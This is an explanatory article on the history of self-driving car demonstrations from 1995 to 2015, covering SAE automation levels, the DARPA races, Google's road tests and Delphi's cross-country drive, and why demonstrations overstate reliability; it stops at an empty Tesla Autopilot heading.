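# Self-driving car demonstrations and the premature forecasts of full autonomy

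## What does it mean to say that a car drives itself?

A self-driving car is a car in which a computer does some or all of the driving. Engineers have built experimental ones since the 1980s. In July 1995, two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles (Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, 2015). Two decades later, car makers and technology companies were forecasting driverless cars for everyone by about 2020, but the forecasts proved wrong. In *The long road to autonomous vehicles*, Freeman (2017) had already asked why the roads were not full of self-driving cars if the technology could cross the country 22 years earlier.

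People called both the 1995 van and the car promised for 2020 "self-driving", but the term meant something different for each. In the van, the computer only steered, while the researchers worked the throttle and brake, according to *Navlab 5*, the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's page about the vehicle. The car promised for 2020 was supposed to need nobody at the controls.

### One trip at six levels

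*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the international engineering association SAE International, provides the standard vocabulary. It sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, based on who steers, who controls the speed, who watches the road and reacts to what happens there, who takes over when something breaks, and whether the system works everywhere or only in certain places and conditions. The taxonomy does not count choosing the destination as driving.

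Take a woman who commutes from a house in the suburbs, along a freeway, to an office in the city centre.

- **Level 0.** She does all the driving. Her car may brake by itself for a moment to avoid a collision, but that leaves her job unchanged, so it does not raise the level.
- **Level 1.** On the freeway, adaptive cruise control keeps her at a steady distance from the car in front, and she steers. A system that steered while she worked the pedals would also be Level 1, which is roughly where the 1995 van belongs.
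- **Level 2.** On the freeway the system both steers and keeps the distance. She is still the driver. There are things on the road that the system cannot recognise, and she has to notice them and act at once.
- **Level 3.** In a freeway traffic jam the car does all of the driving and she can stop watching the road. Then it reaches a crash scene that it cannot get around. It sounds an alert and carries on for at least several seconds while she takes over. She could look away, but she could not go to sleep.
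- **Level 4.** The car drives the whole freeway stretch, and now she can sleep. If she does not wake up in time for the exit, the car brings itself to a safe stop. Or she leaves her own car at home and takes a driverless taxi around the city centre. If the taxi develops a fault, it puts on its hazard lights, pulls over, parks and calls for help.
- **Level 5.** She gets in at home, enters the address of the office and does nothing else, on any road and in any weather that an ordinarily skilled driver could manage. A white-out snowstorm might still stop the car, as it would stop her.

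Most people call Levels 1 and 2 driver assistance. Level 5 is full autonomy in the strict sense, although forecasters have often used that phrase for systems that can do much less.

The steps between the numbered levels are not equal. From Level 1 to Level 2, the computer takes over a second set of controls, but the human's duty stays the same. A one-page chart from SAE International (2021) describes that duty as "You must constantly supervise these support features". At Level 4, there is no human supervisor. A Level 2 system can miss whole classes of event and still be a decent product, because a person is there to cover for it. Without that person, a system on the same road has to deal with everything that happens, or at least detect that it can't and stop somewhere safe. Level 3 is an awkward middle case, because the human need not watch but may still have to take over at short notice.

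That comparison depends on the cars driving on the same road. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, yet a Level 3 car that drives in mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. You learn very little from a car's level unless you also know where it can drive. SAE International accordingly treats the levels as categories and does not rank them by merit or sophistication.

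The levels can also mislead readers of old press coverage, because the manufacturer assigns a level according to what it intends the system to do. No complete set of tests exists that would let outsiders verify it. A prototype of a Level 4 system counts as Level 4 even with a trained person in the seat to catch its mistakes. This convention is sensible for engineers, who need to know what they are building. But it makes "we are testing Level 4 cars" a description of an aim, which a company could truthfully give years before it could let the person out of the seat.

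### The terms that testing and service have added

Where a car can drive itself depends on its operating domain (engineers say "operational design domain"), which is the set of places, roads, speeds and weather for which its makers designed the system. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that works only inside a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Another of its examples is a truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by day, along one prescribed route. Both could be driverless, but neither could make ordinary personal trips. A company may also limit the domain for commercial reasons, such as to leave out a district where it sees no revenue.

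A safety driver is the trained person who sits in a test car and takes over when the system errs. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), which explains the department's new rules, says that safety drivers must monitor the surroundings, the response of the steering and brakes, and the automated system's decisions, and be ready to drive immediately. Under the rules announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company that wants to run ordinary-sized driverless cars commercially in California must first test for 50,000 miles with safety drivers and then for another 50,000 without them.

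Engineers call it a disengagement when the system hands over to the safety driver or the safety driver takes over from it. California used to require companies to report disengagements. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* (2024) covered cases where the technology failed or safety required a switch out of autonomous mode. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that followed these filings, described one in which the parts supplier Delphi reported 178 disengagements in 3,125 miles, or about one every 18 miles. Delphi's reasons included construction zones, emergency vehicles, poor lane markings, cyclists and a traffic light that the car failed to detect.

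Disengagement counts are a poor measure of how close a car is to driving alone, though Consumer Watchdog used them as one. The same car will have more disengagements with a cautious safety driver than with a relaxed one, and more on a hard route than on an easy one. The California DMV has now dropped the reporting requirement, saying it "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because companies had to report precautionary and routine takeovers along with the serious ones. The new requirement covers only takeovers that follow a malfunction or a loss of performance.

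A car without a safety driver may still get help from a person elsewhere. In remote assistance, that person sends the car advice or confirmation when it meets a situation it cannot manage. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane that seems too big to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to go on, but the car still does the driving. If the remote person works the steering and brakes in real time, that is remote driving, which SAE International does not regard as automation.

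A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, was running them in five American cities at the end of 2025. Tesla also called its 2025 service in Austin "Robotaxi," but a Tesla employee sat in the front passenger seat of the cars carrying customers, ready to intervene.

### Four claims in one phrase

SAE International advises against the term "self-driving" altogether. Some people use it when there is no driver in the car, others when there is a person in the driver's seat who isn't driving, and others when the system does any part of the driving. For judging demonstrations and forecasts, it helps to cut the phrase up a little differently, into four claims:

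1. It drove this route once.
2. It drives with a human watching.
3. It drives with no human driver aboard, in one area.
4. It drives anywhere, and you can buy one.

A single trip is enough to prove the first claim. The second requires a system that can handle most situations, plus an attentive person. The third requires a system that always either handles the situation or stops safely, but only within a domain its makers choose, which can exclude snow, freeways or the next town. The makers can't choose the domain for the fourth, because the owner decides where the car goes, and they must also sell the car at a price people will pay. Freeman's experts in 2017 thought the technology was neither good enough nor cheap enough for widespread use.

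Evidence for one claim is weak evidence for the next, but people use "self-driving" for all of them. A newspaper reader who learns that a self-driving car has crossed the country (the first claim) and that self-driving cars are five years away (usually the fourth) will naturally assume that the technology needs only minor improvements.

The meaning of "self-driving car" has also changed over time. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who ran a research group at MIT and later founded several robot companies, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) writes that the phrase originally meant a car that could operate without a driver, either on board or remote. People pictured a family car that would take them wherever they told it to go. Now, he writes, the phrase refers to taxi services that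 feel like Uber or Lyft without the driver. In a September 2025 essay, Brooks added that although the driver's seat is empty, people elsewhere monitor the cars and occasionally send them instructions.

Brooks has a stake in this, since the shift affects how his own predictions score, but a source with no such stake supports his account. According to a short history of the state's rules in the California Legislature's *AB3061*, a bill from the 2023–24 session, the motor vehicle department mainly had personal cars in mind when it drafted the regulations it adopted in 2018, and the industry then "pivoted rapidly" to ride hailing. The industry had promised what the fourth claim in the list above describes, then pursued the third.

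Whether a forecast about driverless taxis came true can depend on whether cars with remote human helpers count as driverless. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would pick up and drop off passengers at arbitrary points before 2032. By January 2025 he conceded that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like exactly that. He declined to count it as a plain miss, because there were humans in the loop and that was not what everyone had been expecting. He has since loosened his standard for another prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 big American cities before 2028. He had meant really driverless, but in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026) he agrees to count services with remote helpers, "since the world has changed out from under me".

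Brooks argues that a taxi that can call on remote humans falls somewhat short of Level 4. SAE International's definitions don't support this, because both of their examples of remote assistance involve a Level 4 vehicle. His statement that nobody was claiming to have reached Level 5 as of January 2026 is better supported.

### Peak performance and reliability

All four claims involve a distinction between peak performance and reliability, which is not specific to cars. Peak performance is what a system does at its best, in conditions that somebody chose. Reliability is how rarely it fails across all the conditions it meets, including ones nobody thought of. A demonstration shows peak performance, but whether a car can do without a human driver depends on its reliability.

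A car can do well in a demonstration without being able to drive on its own, even if nobody cheats. Delphi's test cars had about one disengagement every 18 miles, so a journalist on a five-mile ride would probably have seen a faultless drive and could have reported it honestly. The same car, sent out for a day without a safety driver, would have run into trouble several times. If something had gone wrong during the journalist's ride, the safety driver would have dealt with it in a second or two, so even the failure would have looked fairly undramatic from the back seat.

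The gap narrows as the cars get better, but a short experience of them is still a poor guide to its size. Brooks took about two dozen Waymo rides in San Francisco in 2025, and his complaints about them were about waiting times and being dropped some way from his door. Then, in November, he was standing outside his house on a steep, narrow street while a delivery driver unloaded a nine-foot pallet that stuck out past the side of the truck. An empty Waymo tried to squeeze past, and Brooks walked straight at it until it backed off. It tried twice more before it turned round and left, with help, he suspects, from a remote human. He thinks the car had not detected the delivery driver and could have injured him.

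## What did the demonstrations of 1995 to 2007 show?

Most of the early evidence that a computer could drive came from two long motorway trips in 1995 and three robot races between 2004 and 2007. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held the races. All five events were easier than ordinary driving in specific ways that matter more than the distances covered when judging the later forecasts.

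### Navlab 5: steering across America

Navlab 5, the minivan that crossed the United States in July 1995, only had to stay in its lane on interstate highways. *Back to the Future* (Crowe, 2015) includes a first-hand account by Todd Jochem, then a PhD student, who made the trip with the research scientist Dean Pomerleau. They had built the system in about four months for under $20,000. It had one computer, one colour camera and a GPS receiver. They used the GPS only to measure speed, because cheap GPS was too imprecise to locate the van on a road and they had no digital maps.

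The steering program was called RALPH, for Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler* describes its three steps, and a patent on the method, *System and method for estimating lateral position*, gives the details. First, the program resampled the camera image to remove the perspective, so that lane lines ran parallel instead of meeting at the horizon. Next, it worked out the road's curvature from how far it had to slide each row of the image sideways to line up the marks along the road as straight vertical stripes. Then it added up the brightness in each column to produce a single strip of values, like a barcode for the road. The strip's sideways shift from its expected position gave the distance the van had drifted. The program combined the curvature and the drift into a steering command.

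RALPH could steer by any feature that ran along the road, including ruts, discoloured strips and the position of the car ahead, without having to identify lane lines, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). The method failed where the road had no such features, or where the light hid them or added false ones. New paving without markings, low sun and shadows forced the researchers to take the wheel, though for less than 2% of the distance.

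Because the researchers worked the pedals, the computer never had to judge whether the traffic ahead was slowing down. The interstates also had few crossings, pedestrians or oncoming cars. The drive therefore tested a fairly narrow ability, which was finding the lane with a cheap camera on roads the program had never seen. The program clearly could do this. Pomerleau had expected it to succeed more than 90% of the time, and the drive was partly meant to collect data from the places where it failed. Pomerleau and Jochem then founded a company that used a version of RALPH to warn commercial drivers, who still did all the driving, when they were leaving their lane.

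### VaMP: speed and steering on the Autobahn

Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the Bundeswehr University Munich, had been working on computer control of both the pedals and the steering wheel since the 1980s. Dickmanns (2002) recounts in *The development of machine vision for road vehicles in the last decade* that a computer controlled both when his group's test van drove more than 20 km along an empty stretch of Autobahn in 1987, at up to 96 km/h. By October 1994 the group had a Mercedes saloon called VaMP, which drove near Paris in normal three-lane traffic at up to 130 km/h, alongside a twin car from Daimler-Benz.

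VaMP's computers kept a running model of the road and of nearby vehicles as solid objects moving through space. They used the model to predict where certain edges, such as the lane markings or the lower outline of the car ahead, should appear in the next camera image. They searched for the edges there and used any mismatch to correct the model. Because the model included the position and speed of the car ahead, VaMP could keep its distance from it, which RALPH could not do. According to Dickmanns, this worked reliably out to about 80 metres or more.

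In November 1995 the car drove from Munich to Odense in Denmark, partly in response to the American trip. Dyna-Vision's *A.3.8 Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, Dickmanns's own record, reports more than 1,600 km under computer control, usually at 80 to 130 km/h and once at 180. The car rarely strayed more than 20 cm from the centre of its lane. Its longest uninterrupted stretch was about 160 km, and five stretches exceeded 100 km. Those figures imply at least a dozen interruptions, though there may have been many more.

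The safety driver triggered each of VaMP's more than 400 lane changes because this version of the system had no view of the road behind. At top speed, he was also responsible for spotting distant obstacles. The cameras were black-and-white, which was a serious weakness at construction sites, where German road crews paint yellow lines beside the usual white ones. Dickmanns listed six improvements for the next system and ranked highest the ability to check the quality of its own perception and detect its own errors at every level. A car without a safety driver would depend on that ability to determine when to stop.

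In 2002 Dickmanns wrote that recognition of other vehicles in varied light and weather had not been reliable enough for the market, and that carmakers had instead chosen radar for their first adaptive cruise control. Liability for an autonomous car's accidents was also unsettled, so manufacturers concentrated on driver assistance for public traffic.

### The desert races of 2004 and 2005

On the 1995 trips, a person in the car did what the computer could not. DARPA's Grand Challenge went further by taking the human out of the vehicle. A robot had to cross the Mojave Desert in under ten hours, and its team could not touch it between the start and the finish.

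The first race, on 13 March 2004, offered $1 million for completing a 142-mile course from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. Fifteen robots started. Eight did not reach the one-mile mark, and some crashed within seconds, according to an Associated Press report in The Washington Times (2004), which listed stuck brakes, broken axles, rollovers and faulty satellite navigation among the causes. Route Fifty's *Robot racers* (2004) describes how the top three stopped. Sandstorm, Carnegie Mellon's modified Hummer, got stuck on a berm after 7.4 miles. A dune buggy got stuck on an embankment after 6.7 miles, and a football-sized rock stopped a pickup truck after 6 miles. Carnegie Mellon University's *No team finishes DARPA’s Grand Challenge, but look how far they’ve come* reports that Sandstorm had misjudged a hairpin bend by six inches.

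DARPA doubled the prize and ran a second race on 8 October 2005, over a 132-mile loop from Primm. Twenty-three robots started and five finished. *Stanford takes first in off-road robot competition* (2005) lists the times: 6 hours 53 minutes for Stanford's Stanley, 7:04 and 7:14 for two Carnegie Mellon vehicles, 7:30 for a team backed by a Louisiana insurance company, and 12:51 for TerraMax, a 16-ton truck that missed the time limit.

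The organisers gave the robots a lot of help. Two hours before the start, each team received a file of 2,935 points that marked out the course by latitude and longitude. For each segment, the file also gave the width of the permitted corridor, between 3 and 30 metres, and a speed limit, between 5 and 50 mph. The robots therefore did not have to work out a route or, over much of the course, a sensible speed. When a fast robot caught up with a slow one, officials paused the slow one so that the other could drive round it as a stationary obstacle. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006), in *Stanley*, describe the race as mainly a test of finding the road and avoiding obstacles at high speed.

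### How Stanley drove

Stanley was a diesel Volkswagen Touareg with its sensors on the roof and six computers in the boot, three of which ran the race software. Before the start, a program took about 20 seconds to smooth the official route into a curve that the car could follow. After that, the software made only small corrections to the curve.

The first task was to locate the car. Software estimated its position and direction 100 times a second from GPS, motion sensors and wheel speeds, and could continue for up to two minutes without a GPS signal.

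**Laser mapping.** Five lasers, tilted at different angles, scanned the ground ahead. The software divided the ground into a grid and marked a square as an obstacle if two nearby laser points differed in height by more than a set amount. In its simple form, this test produced enough false obstacles to push the car off the road. An error of less than half a degree in the car's estimated tilt could make flat ground look like an obstacle, and with a threshold of 15 cm the method marked 12.6% of drivable ground as obstacles. The team noticed that the height errors grew with the time between the two laser readings, so they required stronger evidence when the readings were further apart in time. They also tuned the settings on data from a human driver, counting the ground that the driver had crossed as safe. The false alarms fell to 0.002%.

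Stanley's lasers could detect obstacles out to about 22 metres, which was enough for 25 mph, but the team thought the car would need 35 mph to complete the course in time. A camera could see further, but the colour of a desert road changes with the surface, the light and the dust on the lens, so no fixed rule would identify it. Stanley's software instead learned the colours of the ground that the lasers had just found to be drivable, and looked for the same colours further away, up to about 70 metres. It relearned continually, and could adapt from pavement to grass in under a second. The team did not trust the result enough to steer by it, but used it to limit the car's speed. If the camera found no clear road within 40 metres, the car slowed to 25 mph and relied on the lasers.

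Stanley drove at the lowest of several recommended speeds. One was based on the official speed limits and the sharpness of the turns, and another on the slope and roughness of the ground. When Stanley hit a rut, it slowed down and then gradually sped up again. This was too late for the first rut but helped with the next ones, since ruts tend to come in groups. The team set how strongly Stanley slowed down by recording how a person drove over rough ground.

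**Path planning and steering.** Ten times a second, the planner compared possible paths that differed in how far they moved left or right of the smoothed route and how abruptly. It penalised paths that hit obstacles, left the corridor or strayed from the middle of the road, where desert roads have the fewest rocks. To follow the chosen path, the car set its front wheels at an angle given by

steering angle = heading difference + arctan(k × sideways error ÷ speed)

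The heading difference is the angle between the car and the path, and k sets how strongly the car corrects. The first term lines the wheels up with the path, and the second turns them towards it. For small errors, the distance from the path shrinks exponentially. The full controller also corrected for tyre slip and steering delays.

Stanley averaged 19.1 mph, and limits calculated before the start set its speed for 68% of the distance. The sensors were still essential. In Beer Bottle Pass, a narrow mountain road and the hardest part of the course, the car drove on average 66 cm to the right of the official centre line. Thrun and colleagues suspect that driving 66 cm further left would have been fatal in many places.

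Stanley's winning run also had faults. Early in the race, its laser data stalled 17 times, for 0.3 to 1.1 seconds each, and phantom obstacles appeared on its map. The car swerved noticeably four times, once onto a berm that happened to be drivable and once on an open lake bed with nothing to avoid. These errors lost Stanley some time in the desert, but a similar swerve on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic could have killed someone.

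Stanley's team acknowledged in its paper that the car "is unable to navigate in traffic" and that its software could not tell tall grass from rocks.

### The Urban Challenge of 2007

DARPA's next race reintroduced moving traffic. On 3 November 2007, eleven robots set out on the streets of a disused air force base in Victorville, California, to complete missions totalling about 60 miles in under six hours. They had to obey California traffic rules while keeping to their lanes, taking turns at four-way stops, merging, overtaking stationary vehicles, parking, and finding another route when a road was blocked. They shared the streets with each other and with about 50 cars driven by people.

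Six of the eleven teams finished. Carnegie Mellon's Boss, a converted Chevrolet Tahoe, won in a little over four hours at an average of about 14 mph, ahead of Stanford's Junior and Virginia Tech's Odin. Boss used lasers, radar and cameras to track the vehicles around it, and its planning software worked in three layers. The top layer chose the route through the street network, and the middle layer applied the rules of the road, such as whose turn it was at a junction. Stanley had needed nothing like these two layers. The bottom layer worked out the path and speed for the next few seconds.

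Some of the failures were also of a new kind. MIT's Talos pulled out to pass Cornell's Skynet, which was creeping forward and stopping, then cut back in, and the two touched at low speed. Engineers from both universities later reviewed the logs together and found that the software had struggled to detect slow-moving vehicles, phantom obstacles had confused it, and the robots had not anticipated each other's intentions. Two human drivers would probably have resolved the situation with a glance or a wave. Both robots went on to finish. Talos also collided with Caroline, the entry from Braunschweig in Germany, and officials stopped TerraMax after it headed for a building.

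The Urban Challenge tested how robots deal with cars, but it left out several of the hardest parts of city driving. There were no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. DARPA had good reason to leave pedestrians out of a trial of experimental two-ton vehicles. The robots did not have to read signs, because DARPA supplied a digital map of the street network that included the lanes and the places to stop. Speeds did not exceed 30 mph, the human drivers were professionals who knew they were sharing the road with robots, and officials could halt any robot by radio.

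### From seven miles to 132

The five events showed that a camera and a modest computer could follow a lane across a continent, and that computer vision could manage both steering and speed in motorway traffic. They also showed that a robot could drive for seven hours over unfamiliar ground with nobody aboard, and that a few robots could follow traffic rules among other moving cars for an afternoon. None of this was obvious in 1990. The races also helped to settle an argument about whether to put the intelligence in the road or in the car. In the 1990s the US government had been funding research on highways with embedded magnets and sensors to guide cars. After the races, according to Carnegie Mellon University, the car companies embraced making the cars smarter instead.

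The desert races also seemed to show how quickly the technology was improving. In the 19 months between the 2004 and 2005 races, the best distance rose 18-fold, from 7.4 miles to the full 132. RoadTrip America noted that nearly all the 2005 robots went further than any had in 2004. Tony Tether, DARPA's director, compared the achievement to early aviation in Route Fifty's *Stanford grabs DARPA Grand Challenge purse* (2005): "When the Wright Brothers flew their little plane, they proved it could be done." On its page about the races, DARPA later credited them with creating a research community that within a decade made fleets of autonomous vehicles "a near certainty".

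The robots did improve between the two races. Sandstorm, which got stuck after 7.4 miles in 2004, finished second in 2005. But the 18-fold figure is a poor measure of the improvement, partly because the hard sections came at different points on the two courses. In 2004 the road became much harder after about five miles, with steep, narrow slopes and a switchback, and all three leaders stopped within the next two and a half miles. In 2005 the early miles were flat, and Stanley reached its top speed of the race, 38 mph, at mile 5.4. A robot with the same weakness in mountains would have travelled much farther on the second course than on the first.

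The larger problem is that one serious failure ended a robot's race, so the distance covered could jump once the failure rate fell low enough. In its test records, Stanford's team counted a catastrophic failure whenever a human had to intervene. Its robot, Stanley, had one about every mile in December 2004 and one every 20 miles in July 2005. It had none in the last 418 miles before the qualifying event that September.

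Suppose, as a rough approximation, that failures occur at random at a steady rate. A robot that fails every 20 miles on average would then complete a 132-mile course about once in 700 attempts, so the eventual winner would almost certainly have failed to finish three months before the race. If it averaged 200 miles between failures, it would finish about half the time. A spectator would see robots go from almost always failing to often finishing, and would have little reason to expect the next tenfold improvement to look any different. Yet going from 200 miles to 2,000 would raise the chance of finishing only from about half to 94%, and a desert race could hardly show any improvement beyond that.

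## What did the road tests and highway systems of 2009 to 2016 show?

Only very long drives can show whether a car fails once every few hundred miles or once every few thousand. Google began driving such distances in 2009, on public roads in California, with a team that included many veterans of the DARPA races. Over the next seven years, other companies staged long drives of their own, and Tesla sold a highway driving system to ordinary motorists. These cars drove in real traffic, which the desert robots never had to do. But the companies now chose the conditions themselves, and the public mostly saw the drives that went well.

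### Google's ten routes

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, challenged the new team to drive ten 100-mile routes in California without a person taking over. The routes were around the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Lake Tahoe. The team finished the first by December 2009 and the last in mid-2010, according to Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020).

Google's engineers could retry a route after a failure, unlike teams in a DARPA race. Suppose a car needs help once every 100 miles on average, at random. It will complete a 100-mile route alone on about 37% of its attempts, so a team that keeps trying will need about 27 drives on average to complete all ten routes. The team can then truthfully report 1,000 miles without human intervention, even though the car still needs help every 100 miles on average. Waymo does not give the number of attempts, so the car's actual reliability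 could have been much better or worse than in this example. In 2020, the company wrote that demonstration videos are fun to make, and that the real challenge is to repeat the performance over millions of rides.

The cars also had detailed information about each road before they set off. An engineer first drove the route at least once in a car that recorded it with sensors. The most important sensor was a lidar, a laser scanner that spins on the roof and measures distance by timing how long each pulse of light takes to bounce back. Chris Urmson, in *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles*, describes a model with 64 beams that takes over a million measurements a second. (Urmson was the project's technical lead and had earlier helped Carnegie Mellon win the Urban Challenge.) The team used the recording to build a three-dimensional map, and people marked the traffic lights, stop signs and crosswalks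 on it.

When the car then drove itself, the computer matched the live laser picture to the one stored in the map to locate the car to within 10 cm, according to Waymo's *Building maps for a self-driving car* (2016). GPS alone could be wrong by several metres. The computer also looked for differences between the two pictures. *How Google's Self-Driving Car Works* (Gianchandani, 2011) explains that something at the roadside in both pictures was probably a pole or a mailbox, while something new might be a pedestrian. Radars in the bumpers detected fast traffic further away, and a camera identified the traffic light signals.

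Google's cars could do far more of the driving than the 1995 minivan, but unlike the minivan they needed roads that had been mapped in advance. In Scientific American's *Hands-Off Training*, published in 2011, the MIT roboticist John Leonard called Google's results amazing but "very different than turning a robot loose" with little prior information. Urmson said the car would probably be confused if a highway department shifted the lanes half a width to the left and changed nothing else. He said that, with no people on board, the cars would drive pretty well until something unexpected happened.

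### 300,000 miles without an accident

By August 2012, Google had about a dozen self-driving cars on the road at any time. Google's post *The self-driving car logs more miles on new wheels* reported that the cars had driven more than 300,000 miles without an accident under computer control. It also listed snow-covered roads and temporary construction signals among the things the cars had yet to master.

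Stanford CIS's *Google's Self-Driving Cars* quotes a rough calculation by Bryant Walker Smith of Stanford Law School. He estimated that the cars would need to drive themselves more than 725,000 representative miles without a crash to show with 99% confidence that they crashed less often than conventional cars. For fatal crashes alone, they would need 300 million miles. On Smith's figures, cars exactly as crash-prone as human-driven ones would have had about a 15% chance of driving 300,000 miles without a crash. Google's accident-free 300,000 miles would therefore have been decent, though not strong, evidence of safety if the cars had driven alone on a fair sample of roads. But trained people sat in the driver's seats and took over when necessary, so the record reflected the combined performance of the car and the safety driver.

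A better measure is how often the safety driver had to act, though this depends heavily on which interventions are counted. In September 2012 Brin told reporters that the cars had gone about 50,000 miles without a "safety critical" intervention, and that this was not good enough, according to the Mountain View Voice. Four months earlier, Nevada officials had examined one of the cars on a 14-mile drive around Las Vegas, and Google's engineers had to take control twice. Mark Harris obtained the examiners' log through a freedom of information request and published it in *How Google's Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test*. The car handled pedestrians, a weaving cyclist and a freeway merge well. At a construction site where the road was partly blocked, it switched back and forth between automatic and manual modes and braked to a halt, and Urmson, in the driver's seat, had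 to take over. The car also needed help with some turns.

Rates of once every seven miles and once every 50,000 miles could both be accurate, because they can cover different events. A car that stops at roadworks and waits for help has not put anyone in danger, so an engineer may reasonably leave it out of a count of safety-critical events, even though the car would be stuck in the road without a person aboard.

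Google later used a simulator to estimate what would have happened without the safety drivers. For a report covering late 2014 and most of 2015, its engineers replayed 69 occasions on which a driver had taken over for safety reasons. The car would have hit something in 13 of the replays, and the software would have been at fault in 10 of those, Fortune (2016) reported. Only five of the simulated collisions came from the 370,000 miles driven in 11 months of 2015, or one per 74,000 miles. That rate suggests a very good test car that still needed its safety driver, and it is much more informative than a count of accidents that people had prevented.

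### Two rides with a blind passenger

Google's best-known early demonstration was a March 2012 video in which Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, sat behind the wheel of a Prius as it drove him to buy a taco. In its description of the video, *Self-Driving Car Test* (2012), Google described the drive as a technical experiment and mentioned a "carefully programmed route". More than 11 million people have viewed the video.

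MarTech's *Blind Man Is First “Driver” Of Google’s Self-Driving Car* gives more details from the police who helped arrange the ride. Mahan's trip was a mile to a mile and a half long, with police cars in front and behind. A licensed driver sat beside him with an emergency stop button and could control the car through a computer. Engineers had programmed the whole journey in advance, including the turn into the fast-food restaurant, which the car could not ordinarily have made on its own.

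In 2015 (on 20 October, according to the Austin Chronicle), Mahan rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a Google car. The car drove in everyday traffic without a police escort. It handled four-way stops, a school bus and a pedestrian with a pushchair, and turned left across oncoming traffic, according to Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016). Google had scrutinised the car's performance for six months before allowing the ride, and had fitted backup computers, according to NZ Herald's *Google says it has driven more than 2 million miles*.

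The Austin ride was much stronger evidence than the taco trip, because any serious mistake would have had real consequences. But it was only one ride, on a sunny morning, in an area where Google's cars had already driven. Google evidently did not consider the work finished, since its fleet drove another million miles over the following months with test drivers back in the cars.

### Why Google dropped its highway product

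Google had not originally set out to remove the driver. In autumn 2012 its engineers thought the software was good enough to help commuters on freeways, and they lent Lexus cars to employees outside the team. Each volunteer drove to the freeway, merged by hand, settled into a lane and switched the system on. Google told the volunteers to watch the road all the time and be ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to do so, and they knew cameras were filming them.

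The volunteers loved it. One woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) also describes a man who turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. Others put on makeup, and one fell asleep. John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive, showed some of the footage to reporters in 2017 and called the findings "pretty scary", according to Dave's *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017). Krafcik said the company gave up on the product a couple of days after the nap.

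Google's explanation was that people trust a technology very quickly once they see it work, and then find it hard to switch in and out of driving. It cited a Virginia Tech study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, during which a car at 65 mph travels roughly 150 to 230 metres. Some participants in a government study took as long as 17 seconds. A driver who takes the wheel promptly may still not know what is happening around the car.

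Google's volunteers already had about as much reason to pay attention as any customer would. They worked for the company and had made a written promise. They also risked losing the system if the cameras caught them breaking the rules, according to Matousek's *Google's self-driving car project stopped working on a system*. Google could perhaps have designed better alarms, as other companies tried to do. But it concluded that holding a bored person's attention was probably as hard as getting a car to drive itself, and decided to build cars that needed no human driver.

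The trial also casts doubt on whether tests with trained safety drivers show how safe a car would be with ordinary commuters. A car that makes few errors may be very safe with a trained driver watching it. With a commuter, the car will make the same errors, but the commuter may be looking for a laptop when one occurs. Commuters can even become less ready to respond to an error when the car makes fewer of them.

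### Delphi's 99% and the 98% of 1995

In spring 2015 the parts supplier Delphi sent an Audi from San Francisco to New York, 3,400 miles through 15 states in nine days. The car had radars and lidars on all sides, several cameras and precise GPS. Delphi (2015) announced that the car had driven 99% of the way in fully automated mode. Two months later, Delphi's chief technology officer told Congress that the trip took place in daylight with an engineer behind the wheel (Owens, 2015, *Written Testimony of Jeffrey J. Owens*).

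Accounts differ on what the humans did in the other 1%. Durbin (2015), in *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip*, describes two interventions. The person in the driver's seat took over once where traffic was weaving through a construction zone, and again when the car would not move into a busy left lane to avoid police on the right shoulder. A company spokesperson told NBC Philadelphia that humans took over to save time when police or construction blocked the road. *Wired*, quoted in Reason's *Robo-Car Drives Across Country 99 Percent Autonomously*, reported that the human drove when the car left the highway for city streets. If *Wired* was right, the 99% partly reflects how much of the trip was on highways.

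Twenty years earlier, the computer in Carnegie Mellon's minivan had steered for 98.2% of the way across America. The similarity between that figure and Delphi's does not show that the technology had hardly improved in two decades, nor does Delphi's figure alone show that it was 99% finished.

The 1995 figure counts only steering. Delphi's car also controlled its own speed, watched the traffic on all sides and changed lanes. A person worked the 1995 van's pedals for the entire trip, so by Delphi's standard none of the trip would have counted as automated. The 1995 takeovers happened because the camera had lost track of the lane, while Delphi's car mostly had trouble with situations that called for some judgment about other people. Owens told Congress that the car had "performed flawlessly", but he also mentioned the unsolved problem of working out who goes first at a four-way stop when one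 driver nudges forward.

Delphi's trip had an advantage over most tests because its roads were more varied. Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, pointed out in Robohub's *Delphi completes trans-continental drive, and Hyundai goes big* (2015) that few teams had tried a course with so many different roads, and that Google did most of its testing near its headquarters. Delphi's engineers found that lane markings varied a lot between states, and that the car edged away from large trucks beside it. They could fix such problems. But almost all the miles were on highways, which Templeton called the simplest roads for a robot. At the rate of disengagements in Delphi's California testing, one every 18 miles, a 3,400-mile trip would have had about 190. The company could have reported its figures for both the trip and the California testing honestly, since the roads and the counting rules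 were different.

### Tesla Autopilot

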